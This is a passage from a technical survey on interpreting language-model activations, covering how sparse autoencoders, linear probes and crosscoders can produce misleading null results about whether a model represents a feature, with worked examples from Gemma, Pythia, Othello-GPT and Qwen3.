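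The test for absorption starts with tokens that a linear probe classifies correctly but that activate none of the concept's main latents. It then removes the active latents one at a time. A token counts as a case of absorption if removing one latent changes the model's answer much more than removing any other, and that latent points at least slightly in the probe's direction. This rule misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or where the main latent fires weakly. It also fails after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has copied the first-letter information to a later token, so removing latents at the original token has little effect. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test from first letters to families of concepts and also measures partial absorption, in which the main latents account for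 only some of the probe's direction.

Breaking up the co-occurrence during training reduces absorption somewhat. In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) replaced a random 30% of the tokens in the training text with "...". With 20 active latents per token, the score on an absorption benchmark, where higher is better, rose from 86.1 to 88.5 for Pythia-160M and from 90.8 to 94.6 for Gemma 2 2B. With 80 or 160 active latents, masking slightly lowered the score for Gemma. Increasing the number of active latents had a larger effect than masking, and going from 20 to 160 without masking raised the Pythia score from 86.1 to 97.4.

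Latents can also stop firing on a word when the surrounding words change. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026), which worked mainly with Gemma 3 270M, compared the latents active on a noun in sentences like "This is a shovel" with those active on the same noun after adding up to five adjectives. Some of the original latents stopped firing, even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel. The amount of change in the active latents also corresponded poorly to people's judgements of how much the concept had changed. In dictionaries that allow a fixed number of active latents, some loss is unavoidable because each newly active latent displaces another. In other designs, the cause could be the dictionary or a real change in how the model represents the noun.

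### Too few active latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, and that a dictionary with too low an L0 learns the wrong directions. Researchers usually treat the choice as a matter of preference, since a lower L0 gives a simpler description and a higher one gives a more accurate reconstruction.

Suppose feature B is active in 60% of the cases where feature A is, both at strength 1, and the dictionary may use only one latent, which is assigned to A. If the latent points purely along A, it misses B, and the average squared error is 0.6. If its direction is A plus 0.6 times B, the error is $0.6 \times 0.4^2 + 0.4 \times 0.6^2 = 0.24$. The mixed latent reconstructs the activations better, although it no longer represents A alone.

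Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained dictionaries on artificial data with 50 features, of which 11 were active on an average input. A dictionary with an L0 of 11 recovered all 50. At an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures of features, but many were still correct. At an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture, and the dictionary's reconstruction error was 2.73. A dictionary containing exactly the right directions had a higher error under the same limit, 4.88, so training had not simply got stuck in a poor solution. In a smaller experiment, they started training from the correct directions, and it moved away from them. When two features rarely occurred together, the latent for one included a negative amount of the other.

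Mixed latents can produce a null result in an ordinary search. The latent that best matches a concept also responds to things that tend to accompany the concept, so it fails the specificity test and the researcher rejects it. Adding more latents wouldn't help if the number allowed to be active at once stayed the same.

To recognise a poor L0, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure how strongly activations project onto latents that should be irrelevant. They rank the projections of a batch of activations onto all the latents and look at a value about halfway down the ranking. In a good dictionary, latents that far down represent features absent from the text, so their projections should be close to zero. Mixed latents have larger projections because they contain parts of features that are present. In the artificial data, this measure was lowest at the correct L0. For dictionaries of 32,768 latents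 on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply below an L0 of about 200. Small sets of latents also predicted labelled concepts best when L0 was near 200. Many public dictionaries have an L0 below 100, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most dictionaries in use are too sparse.

The figure of 200 may not apply to every feature. In the first-letter experiments, Chanin and colleagues found the cleanest latents at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B and 50 to 100 in the second half. Those dictionaries had different designs and sizes, which may explain part of the gap. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that the same L0 can be too low for some latents in a dictionary and too high for others. So a researcher who finds nothing at one L0 has good reason to search again at several others.

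### What the reconstruction leaves out

A dictionary also leaves part of each activation unexplained. Narayanaswamy and colleagues' unmasked dictionaries for Pythia-160M, with 4,096 latents each, explained 72% of the variance at an L0 of 20 and 88% at an L0 of 160. A feature could be in the unexplained part, and inspecting latents would not reveal it.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, divide this remainder into two parts. Suppose an activation is $x = a u + b v$, where $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular directions of length one, and the dictionary has a latent for $u$ but none for $v$. The reconstruction is $a u$, and the error is

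$$x - \hat{x} = b v = (v \cdot x)\,v$$

which is a linear function of $x$. A missing latent thus leaves an error that a linear map can predict from the activation. Now suppose the dictionary does have a latent for $v$, but the latent fires only when $b$ exceeds some threshold. The error is $b v$ below the threshold and zero above it, and no linear map reproduces that exactly. Engels and colleagues fit the best linear map from activations to errors. They call what it predicts the linear error and the rest the nonlinear error.

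In dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, the linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error vectors. Wider dictionaries had less linear error, as expected if they were learning features that smaller ones lacked. But in the middle layers of the two Gemma models, the nonlinear error remained a roughly constant share of the activations' variance at a given L0, even as the number of latents increased by orders of magnitude. Larger and smaller dictionaries also reconstructed the same tokens worst.

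Engels and colleagues infer that features the dictionary has not yet learned are mostly in the linear part of the error. To test this, they trained a new autoencoder on each part separately. The one trained on the nonlinear error reconstructed its target less well, and its latents were harder to interpret. But when they put reconstructions back into the model, each part of the error raised the loss roughly in proportion to its size, so the nonlinear part contains something the model uses. Extrapolating the trends for Gemma 2 9B suggests that some linear error would also remain in very large dictionaries.

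These results come from general measurements of error, not from searches for named concepts. For a particular concept, a researcher can check whether the error is unusually large on texts that contain it, as it was for "make sure" in GPT-2. The researcher can also train one probe on the reconstructions and another on the errors. If only the probe trained on the errors can predict the concept, the dictionary has left the feature out.

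### Text in which the concept never occurs

A dictionary can only learn from the activations it is trained on. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of refusal, which dictionaries trained on ordinary documents tend to miss. Adding latents would help little, because those documents contain hardly any refusals.

The chance of missing something rare is easy to calculate. If a feature is active on a fraction $r$ of tokens, and its occurrences are independent, the chance that it is never active in $N$ tokens is

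$$(1 - r)^N \approx e^{-rN}$$

A feature that is active on one token in ten million has a 37% chance of not being active anywhere in a sample of ten million tokens. By the rule of three, finding no examples in such a sample shows only that the feature's rate is below about 3 in ten million.

Real occurrences are not independent, because a text that mentions a rare topic once will often mention it again. If the same feature is active ten times in each document where it occurs, only one document in every hundred million tokens contains it. A sample of ten million tokens then has about a 90% chance of containing no occurrences, and the upper limit on the rate rises from $3/N$ to about $30/N$. Counting documents instead of tokens gives a safer limit.

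Training a dictionary on text where a concept is common takes much less data than adding more text where it is rare. If refusals account for one token in ten million on the web and one in a thousand in chats, 10,000 tokens of chat contain about ten examples, as many as 100 million tokens of web text. Before reporting that a latent is missing, researchers should count how often the concept occurs in the dictionary's training text.

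In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) measured how the amount of training text affects which latents a dictionary learns. They trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B on samples of up to 50 million tokens and compared them with a reference trained on 500 million. A latent counted as matched only if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of a single latent in the reference. The table gives the share of matched latents for a design with a ReLU encoder and for BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents.

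| Training tokens | ReLU | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million tokens, and often at 5 million. A good reconstruction score therefore doesn't show that a dictionary has learned the latents it would learn from more text. The dictionaries given less text may also have been trained for fewer steps. Ghosh and colleagues say they kept the number of training steps fixed, but also that they used each activation only once. At their batch size of 2,048, 5 million activations would last only about 2,400 steps, compared with 244,000 for the reference. It is unclear, then, how much of the trend is due to the amount of text alone.

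### Chance in training

Two dictionaries can differ even when they have the same size, L0 and training text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two dictionaries of 32,768 latents on the output of one MLP in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. By a matching rule much like that of Ghosh and colleagues, the two runs shared 42% of their latents. Dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Larger dictionaries for the same model overlapped less, so adding latents does not make the runs more alike.

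Many of the unmatched latents had clear meanings. For example, one run had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest counterpart in the other run responded to fragments of words. Anyone who searched only that run's dictionary might have concluded that the model had no such feature.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. Roughly half of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% in no more than 5%. These figures aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because the model and dictionary size were different and the matching rule compared only decoder directions. The unstable latents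 fired less often and tended to respond to surface patterns such as parts of words. Removing them changed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones. Chance in training is therefore less of a concern for common, influential features than for rare, faint ones, which are also the features a small model is most likely to seem to lack.

With more training, the unstable share fell until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. A higher L0 reduces absorption, but raising it from 32 to 80 active latents increased the unstable share from 5% to 12%. Dictionaries with the older ReLU design and a sparsity penalty had almost no unstable latents, but they reconstructed the activations less accurately.

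Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents in different runs occupied much the same subspace. The runs may therefore describe the same region of activation space with different sets of directions. They tested this with 100 artificial features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Latents for the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while those for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although each run had covered the plane. When a latent is missing from one run, researchers can check whether several latents together reproduce its direction before concluding that the run missed the feature.

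### Estimating what both runs missed

Biologists have a method for estimating how many animals they failed to catch, and it seems well suited to pairs of dictionaries. Berenberg and Bagrow (2018), in *Inferring the size of the causal universe*, explain this method, known as capture-recapture. A biologist catches and tags $n_1$ animals, releases them, and later catches $n_2$, of which $n_{12}$ have tags. If every animal is equally likely to be caught, the tagged share of the second catch should be about the same as the tagged share of the whole population. The population is therefore about

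$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{n_{12}}$$

Berenberg and Bagrow used a refined version of this method to estimate how many causes and effects people recognise. From the overlap between three collections of statements such as "virus causes sickness", they estimated that the collections together covered only about 6% of the total.

Applying the formula to dictionaries is purely an illustration. Paulo and Belrose's two runs had 32,768 latents each and shared 42% of them, or about 13,800. The formula gives a total of about 78,000 features. The two runs found about 52,000 different features between them, so about 26,000 would be missing from both. Each run would have detected 42% of the total.

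Paulo and Belrose's further runs show that this estimate can't be right. Across nine runs, about 35% of latents appeared in only one. If every feature had a 42% chance of appearing in each run, only about 1% ($0.58^8$) of one run's latents would be missing from the other eight. Some latents are therefore much easier to find than others, as Gerasimov and colleagues also observed.

This matters because easily found latents turn up in both runs and inflate the overlap, which makes the estimated total too low. Suppose instead that every run finds all the features in one group, while each feature in a second group has the same small chance of being found. To match both the 42% and the 35%, the first group must contain about 12,000 features and the second about 290,000, with each feature in the second group having a 7% chance of being found per run. The total is then about 300,000, nearly four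 times the first estimate, and the average detection rate across both groups is about 11%.

Splitting causes an error in the opposite direction. One run may have a single latent for bridges, while another has one for the Golden Gate Bridge and one for other bridges. If their directions differ enough, the matching rule counts all three as different features, and the measured overlap is too small. For example, if two runs with 100 latents each cover the same 100 concepts but split 30 of them differently, they share only 70 latents. The formula then gives $100^2/70$, or about 143 features, when there are 100. Runs that learn different directions within the same subspace inflate the total in the same way, so many of the 290,000 features in the second group may not exist.

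Berenberg and Bagrow faced a similar problem because people describe the same cause in different words, so they merged descriptions with very similar meanings before counting. Merging latents with similar directions would remove near-duplicates, but it wouldn't join a general latent to the narrower ones that replace it in another run. Low overlap between two runs is a good reason to train a third before reporting that a feature is missing, but it doesn't give a reliable count of the features that all the runs missed.

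## What a failed probe shows

Probes avoid several of the problems with dictionaries, but their failures are also hard to interpret. A linear probe can miss a property that the activations represent nonlinearly, while a large enough neural network used as a probe can compute the property itself, like the sum of 37 and 48 in the earlier example. Researchers therefore need a probe strong enough that its failure is evidence the property is absent, but weak enough that its success is evidence the activations already represent it.

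### Why information alone cannot define presence

It seems natural to say that a feature is present if the activations contain information about it. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, show why this doesn't work. They treat probing as a way to estimate mutual information,

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

where $T$ is the property and $R$ the activations. $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property in bits, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activations. A probe gives only a lower bound on this quantity:

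$$I(T;R) \geq H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

Here $H_q$ is the probe's average log loss, a penalty for giving the correct label a low probability. A probe that does no better than its baseline gives a lower bound of zero, which is compatible with any amount of information. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend using the most accurate probe available, however complex.

Their main theorem makes the measurement look pointless, because it implies that a model's activations $R$ contain exactly as much information about $T$ as the sentence $S$ does. No function of some data can contain more information about $T$ than the data does (the data-processing inequality). The activations are a function of the sentence, so $I(T;S) \geq I(T;R)$. If no two sentences produce the same activations, someone with unlimited computing power could recover the sentence from the activations, so $I(T;R) \geq I(T;S)$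 also holds and the two amounts are equal. This assumption is mild, since a vector of real numbers can take far more values than there are sentences (the proof ignores rounding).

This argument applies to models of any size, trained or untrained. By this measure, a tiny model with random weights contains as much information about sarcasm as the largest trained model, and every model contains every feature of its input. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should study how easily a property can be extracted, though they don't define ease of extraction themselves.

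Their own experiment shows how much a strong probe can miss. They probed a multilingual version of BERT for parts of speech in eleven languages and compared it with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. Since BERT's activations identify the word, they can't contain less information than its fastText vector. Yet in six of the eleven languages, the probes extracted less from BERT than from fastText. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. Apart from sampling error, the probe therefore missed at least 0.13 bits of information in BERT's activations, although the researchers had trained 50 probes and kept the best.

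### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) offers a way to judge how much of a probe's accuracy comes from what the probe itself learns. Its control task for parts of speech randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, which the word keeps in every sentence. The tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The table gives results for the first layer of ELMo, an older language model.

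| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could have memorised most of the answers. Selectivity can also change how two layers compare. Linear probes were 0.6 points less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but 5.4 points more selective. The first layer may have scored better only because the probes could identify the words more easily there. A small gap in accuracy between two models could have the same cause.

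A control has to match the shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a chain of reasoning into another run would succeed. States from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well from position alone. One of the study's controls therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results beat this control.

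Selectivity helps prevent false finds, but it does not help with null results, and the most selective probe may miss more features. Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity penalises memorisation, which is a real part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the premise that only the probe can solve a control task, after a probe that prompts the language model scored 74% on one. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) avoids tuning for selectivity by measuring how compactly the labels can be described using the activations, so that a complicated probe counts against the result.

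### Information that a given probe can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, put the limit on the probe into the definition of information. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be a class of probes, such as all linear ones. The usable information that activations $X$ contain about a property $Y$ is

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

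where $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average log loss that any probe in the class can reach with the activations, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the lowest it can reach without them. If the class includes every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller class, computation can create usable information. An encrypted message contains everything that the original does, but a reader who can't decrypt it learns nothing from it until someone else does.

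Negation gives a simple example. Let $a$ be $+1$ for a positive adjective and $-1$ for a negative one, and let $b$ be $-1$ if "not" comes before the adjective and $+1$ otherwise. The sentiment of the phrase is the product $ab$, so "not terrible" is positive. Suppose all four combinations are equally common and a layer represents $a$ and $b$ along separate directions. The layer's mutual information with the sentiment is one bit, but the usable information for a linear probe is zero, because the probe's log loss is lowest when it gives both directions zero weight and always predicts 50%. If a later layer computes the product and writes it along its own direction, the mutual information is still one bit, and the usable information for the same kind of probe is now one bit too.

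Leung (2026), in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, ran nearly this test on Gemma 3 1B, using template sentences. A linear probe for the sentiment of the adjective alone was right on every held-out sentence from layer 0 (the input embedding) onward. Accuracy for sentiment with negation was 50% at layer 0 and reached 100% by layer 8. Success at layer 0 would have shown only that the input already contained the answer. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes a conditional form of usable information, which could measure what later activations add to the embeddings.

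With this definition, a claim of absence can be true or false. An experiment can support the claim that linear probes get no usable information about negated sentiment from layer 0, which is narrower than the claim that the model lacks negated sentiment. The usual argument for linear probes is that they find information in a form that later parts of the network could easily use. But a linear probe can fail even when the model represents the relevant facts linearly.

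### The Othello case

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares, and flip the opponent's discs by enclosing them. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model had eight layers and a width of 512, the same width as Pythia-70M. It received only lists of moves, without the board or the rules, yet its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The researchers trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty, to find out whether the model tracked the board.

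Linear probes did poorly, and Li and colleagues concluded that the network had no simple linear representation of the board. Probes with one hidden layer did very well. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used linear probes on the same network again, but labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The table gives the lowest error rate at any layer.

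| Probe | Labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, untrained network | Black, white, empty | 26.7% | – |
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| One hidden layer | Black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | – | 0.4% |

The original labels caused the failure. Let $s$ be $+1$ when black is to move and $-1$ when white is, and let $m$ be $+1$ for the mover's own disc and $-1$ for the opponent's. The product $sm$ is then $+1$ for a black disc and $-1$ for a white one, so predicting colour is the negation problem again. A linear probe can read $s$ and $m$ from separate directions but can't multiply them, whereas a probe with a hidden layer can.

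The error rates fit this explanation. Li and colleagues found that about 47% of squares are occupied on average. A probe that always recognised empty squares and guessed the colour of every disc would be wrong about 23.5% of the time, which is between the two error rates for linear probes with the original labels. Those probes apparently learned which squares were empty but almost nothing about colour.

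The hidden-layer probe could in principle have worked out the board from the moves itself, but the same kind of probe had an error rate of at least 25.4% on an untrained network. The trained network must therefore have done most of the computation. Both teams also edited the activations to change the board they represented, then checked the predicted moves. Nanda and colleagues flipped a disc by adding the direction for "mine" or "yours". The average number of wrong predictions, counted against the legal moves on the altered board, was 2.7 without the intervention and 0.10 with it.

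The original linear result correctly showed that the network had no usable direction for "black", but it was misleading evidence about whether the network represented the board linearly. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between "black" and "mine", and "black" was the obvious label for a human to try. Similarly, a language model might represent the speakers in a dialogue as "the current speaker" and "the other one", and a linear probe for their names could then fail.

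When a linear probe fails and a non-linear one succeeds, the labels are therefore an obvious possible cause. Researchers can also fit separate probes in different contexts. If Li and colleagues had used only positions with black to move, "black" and "mine" would have meant the same thing, and a linear probe should have worked. With the relative labels, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found the board even in one-layer versions of the network, where probing with the original labels would have suggested that it was missing.

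A probe's mistakes can show that the labels are too broad or too narrow. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) trains probes on small sets of neurons and looks at their precision (the share of positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases found). High precision with low recall may mean the neurons respond to something narrower than the label, such as French nouns instead of all French text. Low precision with high recall may mean they respond to something broader, or to several unrelated things.

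### Too few examples, the wrong place, too few dimensions

Even with suitable labels and a direction in the activations, a linear probe can fail because of how the researcher trains it. The number of examples matters most when the model is wide. Suppose that two groups of activations differ along one direction, with averages one standard deviation either side of the midpoint, and that there is equal, independent noise in every direction. A probe that knew the direction would be right 84% of the time. If it must estimate the direction from the difference between the group averages, using $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions, its accuracy on new texts is about

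$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + d/n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In a model of width 2,048, this gives 62% with 200 examples, 76% with 2,000 and 83% with 20,000. With only 50 test sentences, 62% is not clearly better than guessing. At a width of 512, 200 examples would give 70%, so training sets of equal size don't make for an equal comparison between models.

Some properties also need more training examples than others. When Hewitt and Liang cut their training set from about 40,000 sentences to 4,000 or 400, part-of-speech probes kept most of their accuracy and became more selective. The same cut clearly hurt probes that had to identify which word each word depends on grammatically. A researcher can plot accuracy against the number of training examples and, if accuracy is still rising, collect more examples before reporting a null result.

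Class imbalance can also hide a direction. In the example with two groups, suppose that only 1% of texts have the property. The best probe predicts "yes" only when the evidence is very strong, so it detects about one positive case in ten. Its accuracy is 99.05%, compared with 99% for always predicting "no", which looks like a null result. But its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, is still 0.92. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and does not depend on how common the property is. Training on equal numbers of positive and negative examples also solves the problem.

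The choice of negative examples affects what a probe detects. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a politician feature. If the negative examples are random words, a probe can succeed by detecting people in general. If they are names of other people, it may succeed by detecting political content. A model that represents only one of these broader properties would pass one test for a "politician" feature and fail the other.

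A probe also has to be applied to the right layer and token. In Leung's experiment with negation, a probe at layer 3 classified 36 of 64 held-out sentences correctly (56%), which is not clearly better than chance. At layer 8, accuracy was 100%. When researchers don't know which token to use, they can average the activations over a whole passage, as Gurnee and colleagues did for some features. Averaging dilutes features that are active on only a few tokens. If a feature is active on one token in 20 and the noise is independent across tokens, averaging reduces the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of about 4.5.

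Some researchers reduce the number of dimensions before they train a probe, which lowers the number of examples the probe needs but can remove the direction they are looking for. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) gives a measured example. Kazei asked Qwen3-1.7B questions that it often couldn't answer, and probed its activations on the last token of the prompt to predict whether it would refuse or give a wrong answer. The data contained 147 refusals and 402 wrong answers, and each activation had 2,048 dimensions. Kazei first reduced the activations to the 16 directions along which they varied most, then trained the probe on those.

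A public dictionary for the base version of the same model contained a latent that fired on every refusal and promoted the word "As", as in "As of my knowledge cutoff". No direction within the 16 dimensions had a cosine similarity above 0.37 with that latent, and the probe's direction reached only 0.16. Reaching 0.5 took about 60 dimensions. Comparing directions to check whether the probe had found the latent would have shown almost no match.

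Even so, the probe's AUROC was 0.944, compared with 0.895 for the latent alone, and combining the two brought no improvement. Refusals evidently differed from wrong answers along several directions, and the 16 dimensions kept enough of them for the probe to tell the two apart. A probe would be more likely to miss a property without such correlates. If the property's whole signal lay along a direction with a similarity of 0.37 to the reduced space, only about 14% of the signal's variance would remain. Kazei repeated the analysis with 4 to 64 dimensions, a check that a null result also needs, and the best accuracy for each property changed by at most about five points.

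### When a probe and a dictionary disagree

Linear probes sometimes detect properties that dictionaries represent poorly. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported such a result for detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Ordinary linear probes did this almost perfectly, even on kinds of prompts absent from the training set. Probes limited to a few latents from a sparse autoencoder did worse on the new kinds of prompts. Training the dictionary on chats closed about half of the gap, as the earlier example of refusal would suggest.

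*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared probes on latents with other probes over a large collection of datasets. The latents did better on some datasets but gave no consistent advantage. On one dataset, every set-up scored at least 0.99. On another, scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.86, so the choice of method there could decide whether a researcher reported finding the feature or finding almost nothing. Both studies measured how well latents work as inputs to a classifier, not whether a person searching the dictionary would have found a suitable latent.

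If a linear probe detects a property on the same layer and texts where a dictionary search found nothing, and the probe passes its controls, the dictionary's null result is no longer evidence that the activations lack the information. The dictionary may have left the property out of its reconstruction or spread it over several latents. But the model could still have no single feature for the property. Suppose it has separate, nearly perpendicular directions for robins, owls and penguins, and none for birds in general. A linear probe can add the three directions together and detect birds almost perfectly. A researcher can check for this by training the probe on robins and owls and testing it on penguins. The probe should still work if it relies on a direction common to all birds, but should fail if it added up separate directions.

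In Kazei's study, the probe separated refusals from confident wrong answers. The dictionary had several latents for refusal, but Kazei found none that marked wrong answers as such. These results are compatible, because a probe can tell two groups apart using a feature active in only one of them. Kazei suggests that this model answers by default, so no special feature marks a wrong answer. The evidence for this is limited, since the dictionary explained only about half of the variance in these activations.

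A dictionary can also succeed where a probe fails. It learns its directions from unlabelled text, so a researcher with 200 labelled examples can test a latent without estimating 2,048 weights. In the earlier example with two groups, a latent with exactly the right direction would give the full 84%. The researcher still has to choose that latent from thousands, and whichever does best on the 200 examples will look good partly by luck, so it needs testing on new ones.

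### Information the model does not use

A successful probe rules out some kinds of absence, but the model may not use what the probe reads. Kazei trained one refusal probe on activations after the model's final normalisation step and another on activations just before it. They were almost equally accurate, at 89.4% and 88.9%. Kazei then added each probe's direction, scaled to about 0.9 times the activations' average length, to activations that had led to wrong answers. Despite the probes' similar accuracy, the first direction changed the most likely next word to a typical refusal opening in 92% of cases, and the second did so in only 41%.

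One of the dictionary's latents had an even weaker link to the output. It seemed to stand for apologies such as "Sorry", and its activity was a good predictor of refusal, present on 97% of refusals. Yet the refusals did not contain those words, and when Kazei amplified the latent, none of 60 new answers began with "Sorry" or "Oops". The latent did raise the chance of a different opening, "There", so its apparent meaning was a poor guide to its effect on the output.

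Pushing activations along a direction shows whether the direction can change the output, not whether the model normally relies on it. Removing the direction is a better test of reliance, but it can give a misleading null result if the model has another way to reach the answer. This may be true of a network that predicts Othello moves. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the network often got the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suspect that simpler rules are enough when few squares are empty. Changing the board in the activations still changed the predicted moves in these positions, so the network had not stopped using it. But if the simpler rules are enough on their own, removing the board there might leave the moves almost unchanged. A researcher who tested only late positions could then wrongly conclude that the network never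 uses the board.

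## Comparing two models with one shared dictionary

Dictionaries and probes examine one model at a time. To claim that a small model lacks a feature of a larger one, researchers have to compare two searches, which can differ by chance even when the models do not, as Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries did. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one dictionary for both models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a research note they described as preliminary.

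### One code and two decoders

Most work with crosscoders compares a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with a chat model that developers made by training the base model further on conversations. Both models read the same text, and researchers record their activations at the same layer and token. One encoder reads both activations:

$$f_j(x) = \text{ReLU}\left(e_j^{\text{base}} \cdot h^{\text{base}}(x) + e_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot h^{\text{chat}}(x) + b_j\right)$$

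Each model then has its own decoder, which rebuilds that model's activation from the shared code:

$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{chat}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

A latent has the same value for both models on any given token, but its decoder vectors can differ in direction and length. The relative decoder norm compares the lengths:

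$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right)$$

Each latent gets a number that compares the lengths of its base and chat vectors. The number is 0.5 if the lengths are equal, 1 if the base vector has length zero, and 0 if the chat vector does. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) call a latent chat-only if its number is at least 0.9, so its base vector is at most a fifth as long as its chat vector. They count latents between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared.

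A base vector of length zero seems to be direct evidence of absence. In an ordinary search, a researcher who finds no suitable latent can't tell whether the dictionary missed the feature. Here the latent exists and fires on text given to both models, and training could have given it a direction in the base model. Such a direction would have reduced the reconstruction error if the base model's activations contained the concept. So it was natural to suppose that chat-only latents represented concepts the model acquired in later training.

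### How a sparsity penalty can remove a direction

That reasoning leaves out the sparsity penalty. The original crosscoder minimises the reconstruction errors of both models plus

$$\mu \sum_j f_j(x)\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

where $\mu$ sets the weight of the penalty. A direction in the base model is worth having only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. Minder and colleagues show that this can produce a false chat-only label in two ways, which they call complete shrinkage and latent decoupling.

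Complete shrinkage affects concepts that the base model represents more weakly than the chat model does. Suppose a concept has strength 1.5 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, $\mu = 1$, and the loss uses squared errors. As in a single autoencoder, the loss is lowest when the recorded strength equals the true strength minus $\mu/2$, or zero if that is negative. The crosscoder therefore records 1.0 for the chat model and nothing for the base model. Recording the full 0.4 would reduce the squared error by 0.16 but add 0.4 to the penalty. The latent looks chat-only, although the base model has the concept at more than a quarter of the chat model's strength.

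The problem comes from adding the two lengths separately. An ordinary autoencoder trained on the two activations joined end to end would instead penalise the length of the joined vector. In the example, that length is $\sqrt{1.0^2 + 0.4^2} \approx 1.08$, so the base direction would add only 0.08 to the penalty and would be worth including.

Latent decoupling can happen even when a concept is equally strong in both models. Suppose both models represent the concept along the same direction at strength 1. Out of ten texts, the concept is active in both models on six, only in the chat model on two, and only in the base model on two. The table shows two sets of latents that each reconstruct these activations perfectly.

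| Latents | Penalty over ten texts | Latents active, summed over texts |
|---|---|---|
| One shared, one chat-only, one base-only | 12 + 2 + 2 = 16 | 6 + 2 + 2 = 10 |
| One chat-only, one base-only | 8 + 8 = 16 | 8 + 8 = 16 |

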